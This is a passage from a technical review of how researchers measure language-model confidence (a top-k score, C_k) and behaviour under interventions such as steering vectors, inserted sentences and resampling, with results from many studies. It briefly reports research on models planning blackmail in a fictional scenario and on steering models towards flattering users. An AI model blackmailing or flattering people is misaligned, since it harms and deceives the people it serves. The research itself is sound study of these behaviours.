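1. **Fixed text.** Both versions of the model score the same traces, half written by each version. The researcher subtracts C_k position by position, averages the differences within each problem, and calculates the uncertainty over problems, since neighbouring tokens are not independent.
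2. **Several values of k.** The researcher saves the full distribution if possible and reports C_k at, say, 2, 5, 10 and 20, together with the entropy and the top token's probability.
3. **Free generation.** Each version answers every problem several times. A scorer who doesn't know which version wrote the text judges the behaviour of interest. Length and unfinished answers are reported too.
4. **Random controls.** The whole procedure is repeated with random vectors of equal size.
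5. **Several strengths.** The researcher checks whether the change in C_k puts different vectors and strengths in the same order as the change in behaviour does, and whether it does so better than a simple distance between the distributions.

Only the last part tests whether C_k measures strength. One intervention that changes both confidence and behaviour doesn't show that bigger changes in one go with bigger changes in the other. Finding the same direction of change across values of k isn't enough either. In the example where the nineteen lower tokens became rarer, confidence rises at all the usual values of k (C_2 by 3.5 and C_5 by 5.5), though the next token is almost always the same.

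*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses nearly the same design to measure behaviour, but does not measure C_k. The study steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattering the user. Raj chose the steering layer and strength on one set of questions and tested them on another. Across 109 combinations, steering raised the probability of the intended answer in a two-option choice by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of equal length had an average effect near zero.

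In free generation, the same steering worked less consistently. A blinded language model scored the responses from 0 to 4. Flattery scores changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of responses because at least one response never ended. That was reasonable for the judging, but a study of confidence should report such cases, since endless repetition can raise some confidence scores.

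### How large is an equal random vector?

Two steering vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, because models are more sensitive in some directions than in others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matches vectors by their effect on unrelated prompts, adjusting the strength of each until the KL divergence between the original and steered predictions is about 0.1. For small interventions, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the divergence.

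At equal divergence, random vectors produced 26.5% as much change as the real steering vector on a test of whether Qwen3-14B would resist agreeing with a user's false claim. About a quarter of the apparent effect could come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. The rest seems to depend on the direction, since reversing the real vector reversed the effect, from +4.23 to −3.90. A similar control for C_k would show whether a change in confidence is specific to the intervention or follows from any disturbance of that size.

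Another popular control builds a vector from the same examples after randomly reversing their labels. This control is not fully neutral. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of these vectors pointed substantially in the direction of the real one, with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and others pointed the opposite way. Raj also used shuffled labels and found an average effect near zero, but strong positive and negative effects can cancel in an average, so the spread of the control results matters as much as their mean.

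Experiments also need to control for the format of the answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length and expressed the effect in units of the random variation. The effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels and zero when the labels were reversed. This suggests that the vectors had captured partly the labels and partly the meaning, and that these two influences cancelled out under the reversed labels.

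For interventions on text, the matching control is a neutral sentence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) added single sentences to 240 partial reasoning traces. A neutral sentence changed the model's preferred action in 9.6% of cases, so without this control, researchers would attribute some such changes to the content of the sentence they were testing. A sentence asserting that the action the model already preferred was correct raised that action's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

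### Distances between predictions

Total variation and KL divergence compare each token's probability before and after the intervention, so they can detect a swap that C_k can't. Total variation is easier to interpret. A distance of 0.85 means that the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens is 85 percentage points. KL divergence has no upper limit and depends on which distribution comes first. It gives more weight than total variation does to tokens that become much rarer. It still gives them far less weight than C_k does, because it weights each token by its original probability.

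Like C_k, neither distance distinguishes a change of wording from a change of meaning. Both also measure the change at a single position, and small differences can add up over a long text. In the example with a distance of 0.002, a model sampling from the full distribution would have drawn one of the nineteen unlikely tokens about four times in 2,000 tokens before the intervention, and almost never after it. If one of those tokens was "wait", the trace might have turned out differently. But with the common top-p setting of 0.95, the sampler discards all nineteen both before and after the intervention, so the text can't change. The distance should therefore also be computed with the sampling settings the model will use.

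### The probability of an answer

A measure tied to a particular outcome avoids some of these problems. Pres and colleagues propose writing two continuations for each prompt, one that shows the intended behaviour and one that shows the opposite, and comparing their likelihoods with and without steering. Unlike a confidence score, this comparison shows whether steering moved the model towards or away from the intended behaviour. It also distinguishes promoting that behaviour from suppressing its opposite.

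The test used 50 prompts per behaviour on Llama 2 7B Chat. Inference-time intervention made truthful continuations more likely and false ones less likely, each by 0.08 on the rescaled measure. The vector for preferring immediate rewards made both kinds of continuation less likely, by 0.02 for those that matched this preference and 0.05 for those that opposed it. These figures come from the quarter of the examples on which the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the intended behaviour.

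The proposal also has weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so Llama might never produce them. The rescaling uses only the two most extreme examples for each version of the model, so outliers can distort it. A shift in likelihood also may not change what the model does. When Luo and colleagues tested their vector for Qwen3-14B on new factual claims, the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits grew by 0.37, but the share of right answers did not reliably increase.

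### Scoring the steps of a trace

Researchers use answer probability to find out which reasoning steps a model relies on. The simplest method is to cut the trace off early. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures the probability of the answer after each token of the trace and compares it with the probability after the whole trace. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, averaged over all the cut points. A score of zero means the answer was equally probable at every point, so the written reasoning did not change its probability.

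A cut removes everything after it, so it doesn't isolate a single step. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead makes small changes to the numbers in one step and asks for the answer immediately. The test is run twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes in the answer's probability. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are altered too. The score is (0.01 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.2. The first test alone would have shown almost no effect, because the earlier steps contained the same information.

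By this measure, many steps have very little effect. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. To check the measure, the researchers deleted steps from the traces of a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model. Most of the accuracy remained when they removed up to half the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, but it fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps.

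In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights instead of the text. They train the model briefly to make one step less likely, then measure the change in the average log-probability of the answer, keeping the answer and the preceding text fixed. They argue that entropy and token confidence describe how the model behaves at a step, not whether the answer depends on that step. For example, a model can be certain of a step that is trivial, or uncertain of one that is crucial to the answer.

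Their evidence supports this argument, though on a small scale. They removed the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces produced by a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy generally stayed higher than when they chose the steps by entropy, especially after large cuts. In a separate test, suppressing a high-scoring step changed the model's answer much more often than suppressing a low-scoring one. Accuracy on unrelated questions was similar in both cases, so greater general damage to the model doesn't fully explain the difference.

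The choice between probability and log-probability can matter in principle. A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, while a log-probability can fall without limit. But log-probability also magnifies differences between small probabilities, even when the model would no longer give the answer in either case. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures after damaging the reasoning of four models in eight languages. The measures ranked the responses almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 or more. Both also agreed fairly well with whether the answer changed, and the correlations among all three measures were at least 0.67. C_k has no comparable link to the answer, because it contains no term for any particular outcome.

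### Resampling the outcome

The most direct way to measure an intervention's effect is to let the model finish many times and count the outcomes. *Thought Anchors* (2025) generates 100 continuations that keep a given sentence in a trace and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else in its place. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers. This measure captures everything that follows from the change, including later corrections, and ignores differences in wording that don't affect the answer.

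Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that models often make such corrections by restating an idea after a researcher has removed it, so a single deletion can make an important step look irrelevant. They therefore resample until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace. They also compared ways of inserting a sentence, such as one expressing doubt, into traces in which a model was planning blackmail in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had effects near zero on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. An artificial edit may therefore have a weak effect because it fits the text poorly.

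Resampling takes a lot of compute and is still imprecise. If an outcome occurs half the time, the difference between two sets of 100 continuations has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so detecting small effects takes many more runs. Answer probabilities take far less compute and can help choose which steps or steering strengths to resample. C_k could help in the same way, but only after a study has shown that it ranks interventions in roughly the same order as their outcomes do.

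## What have intervention studies found when they measured both confidence and behaviour?

In the few studies that changed a model and measured both its confidence and its behaviour, the two often didn't change together. One study, from Yale, found that prompts that raised accuracy usually lowered C_k, and that the same training data raised C_k in one model and lowered it in another. Other studies found that steering or inserted sentences can change whether a model answers, reconsiders or calls a tool, but they measured confidence as an answer probability, a stated rating or entropy, or didn't measure it. Hardly any other published work appears to report C_k before and after an intervention, so most of the evidence for using it to measure an intervention's effect concerns other quantities.

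### Prompts that lowered C_k and raised accuracy

Gani and colleagues ran seven models on five question sets covering contest mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), expert questions from many fields (HLE), law (LegalBench) and reasoning about short stories (MuSR). A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisively each step was worded, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the rescaled C_5.

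For two of the models, they compared a plain prompt with two others. One asked the model to express its confidence or uncertainty in words as it reasoned. The other added a system prompt stating that the model was precisely aware of its own uncertainty and listing 17 phrases for it to choose from, each with a probability, such as "almost certain" for 0.92. The table averages the results over the five question sets.

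| Model | Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Decisiveness | Rescaled C_5 | Hidden-state estimate | Resampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | Plain | 49.9 | 0.717 | 0.766 | 0.730 | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Express uncertainty | 52.5 | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Phrase list | 55.4 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.663 |
| QwQ-32B | Plain | 58.5 | 0.628 | 0.694 | 0.813 | 0.760 |
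| QwQ-32B | Express uncertainty | 58.4 | 0.622 | 0.677 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| QwQ-32B | Phrase list | 59.1 | 0.622 | 0.679 | 0.772 | 0.750 |

C_5 was lower than with the plain prompt in 19 of 20 comparisons on individual question sets, while accuracy was higher in 16. The clearest case is the DeepSeek model on AIME, where the phrase list lowered C_5 from 0.909 to 0.855 and raised accuracy from 62.8% to 77.2%, a gain of about 134 problems out of 933. Treating higher C_k as a sign of better reasoning would have meant rejecting the more accurate prompt.

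Although both prompts were about wording, they barely changed it. The largest shift was on LegalBench, where the phrase list made the DeepSeek model sound more decisive rather than more cautious (0.754 compared with 0.666).

The researchers did not score the same text under each prompt, so these results don't show that the prompts made the model less sure of anything in particular. Phrases such as "there's a very good chance" have many possible substitutes, and writing more of them could lower C_5 by itself. The other prompts may have raised accuracy simply because more traces finished, since many of the DeepSeek model's AIME traces with the plain prompt ran close to the limit of 20,380 tokens. The paper plots trace length only for the plain prompt, so the plots can't be used to check this.

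### The same training data moved C_k in opposite directions

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary instruction-following models with versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Each row gives the ordinary model's value, then the reasoning version's.

| Model | Questions | Rescaled C_5 | Decisiveness | Median trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
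| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME | 0.775 → 0.842 | 0.793 → 0.634 | 1,300 → 9,900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SuperGPQA | 0.739 → 0.787 | 0.804 → 0.463 | 800 → 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AIME | 0.964 → 0.874 | 0.974 → 0.750 | 900 → 9,600 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SuperGPQA | 0.909 → 0.822 | 0.959 → 0.584 | 800 → 8,100 |

After training, both models wrote about eight to eleven times as much and sounded far more hesitant. But C_5 rose in Llama and fell in Qwen, so neither the size nor the sign of its change would have shown what the training did.

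The paper concludes that reasoning training makes models sound more cautious without lowering their internal confidence. That fits Llama, but Qwen's C_5 fell by about 0.09 on both question sets. C_5 may largely reflect the kind of text a model writes, which would fit the results for both models. They learned to write the same kind of text during training, and the gap between their C_5 values on AIME shrank from 0.19 to 0.03.

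In a third comparison, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has lower C_5 and more decisive wording than Qwen3-8B, which shares its base model.

### Three estimates for one trace

The two other estimates in the study often disagreed with C_5 about the same text. In one example, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier court decision. Its trace included a statement of uncertainty, and its answer was correct. For this trace, rescaled C_5 was 0.676, the estimate from hidden states was 0.726, and the estimate from resampling each step was 0.880.

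The estimates disagree about the effects of interventions as well as the level of confidence, though the differences in level might only reflect differences in scale. When QwQ-32B received the phrase list on SuperGPQA, the hidden-state estimate fell from 0.859 to 0.730, C_5 fell from 0.668 to 0.658, and the resampling estimate rose from 0.699 to 0.701. Depending on the estimate, a researcher could report a large loss of confidence, a slight one or none. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 46.9%.

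Of the three, C_5 was the most closely related to wording. Its rank correlation with decisiveness was 0.631 across traces and 0.445 across steps, compared with 0.104 and 0.163 for the resampling estimate. This agrees with other evidence that C_k mostly responds to local text. But a correlation between traces doesn't mean two quantities will move together under an intervention. In Llama, reasoning training raised C_5 while decisiveness fell sharply.

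The resampling estimate has a different weakness, because it can be high when a model reliably repeats a bad step. In a MuSR story about a camera lens that belongs in a safe, the DeepSeek model wrongly chose a storage area after 11 steps, with an estimate of 0.927. When prompted to express uncertainty, it took 51 steps and chose the safe, with an estimate of only 0.670.

### Steering a model to answer or abstain

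Some of the strongest evidence that an internal confidence signal can affect behaviour comes from steering experiments, though these did not use C_k. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They defined confidence as the probability the model gave to an option's number, after adjusting the temperature so that the probabilities matched accuracy as closely as possible.

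Researchers built a steering vector for Gemma 3 27B using questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they measured the gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of abstaining. They took the average activations for 25 questions with large gaps and subtracted the average for 25 questions with small gaps. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model answered 500 other questions.

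Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence setting and 53.7% at the high-confidence setting, which implies that only about half of the extra answers were right.

Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to try to divide the effect between two routes that could have produced it.

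- **Redistributed confidence.** Steering could move probability from the abstain option to the best answer.
- **A changed policy.** Steering could make the model more willing to answer at the same level of confidence in its best answer.

The paper measured effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of abstaining to the probability of answering. Each unit of steering towards high confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82. It also widened the gap between the best answer and the abstain option by 0.11, and each unit of widening lowered the log-odds by 5.15. Multiplying the last two numbers gives the effect of redistributed confidence, which the paper reports as 0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect. The policy route contributed 0.22, or 26.2%, and a direct effect of 0.32 remained. The parts add up to more than the total because the model used in the analysis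 is not linear.

The 67.1% is less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained when the abstain option was more probable than every answer. The redistribution measure is the change in the gap in probability between the abstain option and the answers. This is almost the same thing as the outcome, so we would expect most of the effect to pass through it. The analysis can't show that a separate estimate of whether an answer is right controls the decision.

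An earlier phase of the experiment avoids this problem, though it involved no steering. The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence before giving it the option to abstain. When its confidence was 0.1 higher, the model was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain later. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

C_k could have missed the steering effect altogether, since it stays the same if the abstain option and the best answer swap probabilities.

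### Stated confidence and answer probability predict different things

In Kumaran's (2026) *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The main tests used four models without long reasoning on two question sets.

Confidence ratings in words predicted the later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. For calibrated answer probability, the median difference was only 0.018. Answer probability also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings.

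This difference could arise even if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, as long as the model abstained whenever the rating was low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that answer probability could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention but barely predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. A measure can therefore predict a model's behaviour well even if it predicts correctness poorly, so a study of C_k would need to test the two separately.

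### Steering a model to stop reconsidering

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they have already reached. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied this in three 32-billion-parameter models. About 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average.

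After each proposal, the researchers added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a confidence vector. For comparison, they built a commitment vector from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones.

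Steering up rather than down changed the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar by 0.59 to 0.74 with the confidence vector and by 0.56 to 0.81 with the commitment vector. Only the confidence vector had much effect on the stated confidence rating, which changed by 4.3 to 6.1 points, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for the commitment vector. Two interventions can therefore have nearly the same effect on backtracking but very different effects on confidence.

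The researchers steered continuously after a proposal in the middle of a trace, choosing strengths that hardly changed accuracy. Steering towards confidence removed an average of 4.18 later proposals and 1,323 tokens, while steering towards doubt added 4.75 proposals and 2,511 tokens. Gently steering towards confidence from the start of a trace shortened the text by 8% to 20%, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. The Olmo model's accuracy on a 2026 mathematics contest dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, a difference of six traces out of 120. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered much of the average accuracy loss but gave up about half or more of the reduction in length.

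Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with editing the text, which is relevant to whether next-token measures can rank interventions. They took cases where the model had proposed an answer and then reconsidered, and either steered at the last token or added a sentence confidently restating the answer.

| Intervention | Fall in probability of a backtracking word (points) | Rise in traces that stopped reasoning within 128 tokens (points) |
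|---|---|---|
| Steering towards confidence | 48 to 71 | 11 to 26 |
| Adding a confident sentence | 3 to 31 | 16 to 44 |

In all three models, steering changed the next token more than the added sentence did, but the added sentence had a larger effect on whether the model stopped. Ranking the two interventions by their effect on the next token would therefore give the wrong order for their effect on stopping. Adding a neutral sentence that restated the answer also increased stopping by 6 to 24 points, so much of the added sentence's effect came from restating the answer.

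The measure closest to C_k in this study was token entropy, averaged over the sentence that proposed an answer. It had no significant relationship with whether the proposal was the last one. Entropy and C_k can diverge, so this doesn't rule out a relationship for C_k, but it gives little reason to expect one.

Successful steering also does not prove that a model normally uses the steered direction. In Olmo and Qwen, proposals whose activations lay further along the confidence vector were more likely to be final, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the DeepSeek model the correlation was zero, although steering along the vector worked there too.

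### "Confidence vectors" chosen for low entropy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, found confidence vectors without asking the model for ratings. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned directions, on activations from the breaks between reasoning steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They then searched for the directions that, when added to those activations, most reduced the entropy of the next-token distribution over the whole vocabulary. Confidence in this study therefore means low entropy rather than high C_k.

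Intervening with these directions on the AIME 2025 problems cut the average number of reflection steps, in which the model rechecks earlier work, from 90.5 to 33.8. Steps in which it switched to another approach fell from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy changed little, falling from 23.3% to 20.0%, or one problem out of 30, but 30 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

Much of this may be due to where the researchers measured entropy: at breaks between steps, when the model is about to choose how to begin the next one. Lowering entropy there could mean favouring one kind of opening over another. The most common openings did change from words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" to numbers and other pieces of calculation. The vectors might reduce reflection by controlling how sentences start, rather than by changing any broader estimate of whether the reasoning is right.

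The main results also omit the entropy of the steered text, which would be useful because readers can't tell from the labels "positive" and "negative" alone which kind of steering lowers entropy. The method strengthens or removes whatever part of an activation already lies along the confidence vector. On two other question sets, positive steering increased reflection and negative steering reduced it. On GPQA, for example, there were 53.2 reflection steps without steering, 61.4 with positive steering and 37.3 with negative steering.

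### Suppressing and injecting phrases

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* changed the words in models' reasoning and measured the probability of the final answer. It tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. After each stretch of reasoning, the researchers added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability of the chosen option as a share of the total for all options. They then used a regression to identify phrases associated with high or low confidence. Some were surprising, such as "options hmm", which was associated with high confidence in one DeepSeek model.

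The researchers instructed each model either to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence (suppression) or to use them (injection). The table shows calibration error (lower is better) and accuracy in percent.

| Model | Error, baseline | Error, suppression | Error, injection | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, suppression | Accuracy, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
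| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 49.6 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 79.5 | 73.4 | 71.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27.4 | 50.1 | 29.7 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 24.5 |

Suppression reduced calibration error in six of the seven models, which the paper treats as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. Injection also reduced it in five, although the paper states that injection made the models more overconfident. If opposite instructions have the same effect, the most likely cause is something they share, such as the presence of an extra instruction.

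Calibration error is also a poor stand-in for confidence, because it depends on accuracy too. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error. After injection, Phi-4 mini had an accuracy of 24.5% and a calibration error of 0.132, so its average confidence was at most 37.7%. Before injection, it was overconfident with an accuracy of 66.0%, so its average confidence was above 66.0%. Injecting "confident" phrases therefore lowered both the model's confidence and its accuracy, while its calibration error fell.

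Suppression may have raised R1 Qwen3's confidence even as its calibration improved. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or 95.7% before suppression and 99.2% after. Its calibration would then have improved only because it answered more questions correctly.

A cleaner version of the experiment lowered the logits of the phrases directly instead of giving instructions. A mild penalty reduced calibration error in several models and mostly preserved accuracy. Banning the phrases outright was less reliable and substantially reduced accuracy in Qwen2.5. In the regressions, many phrases with a strong link to confidence had almost no link to accuracy.

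### One sentence of confidence or doubt

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how an inserted statement of confidence affects a model's behaviour, but they did not measure the model's confidence. Each model reasoned about a question and could then answer or call a search tool. Just before the end of the reasoning, the researchers added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", then let the model continue. The text before the added sentence was identical in both cases, so the comparison isolates the sentence's effect.

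All nine open models used tools more after doubt than after confidence on both question sets, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The difference ranged from 1.3 points for the largest Gemma 4 model to 66.5 for a smaller one, both on the same question set. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, two larger models accessed through their providers, it was between 53 and 70 points.

The sentences did much less to send the right questions to the tool. The researchers counted a change of action as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had failed without help, or switched to answering on one it had solved. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%. The share expected by chance depends on how many questions a model can solve alone. If it solves 70%, only 30% of random switches to the tool would be well targeted. The median improvement over a random baseline matched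 to each model's opportunities was two percentage points.

A few models were more selective. Qwen3-4B beat the random baseline by 18.8 points on one question set, but by only 1.4 points on the other. How much a model changed its tool use hardly predicted how well it targeted the change, with a rank correlation of 0.13. This weak correlation is partly a result of the scoring, since a model that obeyed the sentence every time would match the random baseline exactly.

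The sentence "This is the answer I arrived at" was meant to be neutral and usually made little difference. But on one question set it lowered Qwen3-32B's tool use by 31.4 points, perhaps because it implied that the question was settled. Saxena and Upadhyay therefore compared confidence with doubt rather than with the neutral sentence.

The models had some useful information about when they needed help. With no inserted sentence, they called the tool more often on questions they would fail than on questions they would solve in 17 of 18 cases, by a median of 5.6 points. Inserting a sentence changed far more decisions than that, but the changes depended little on this information.
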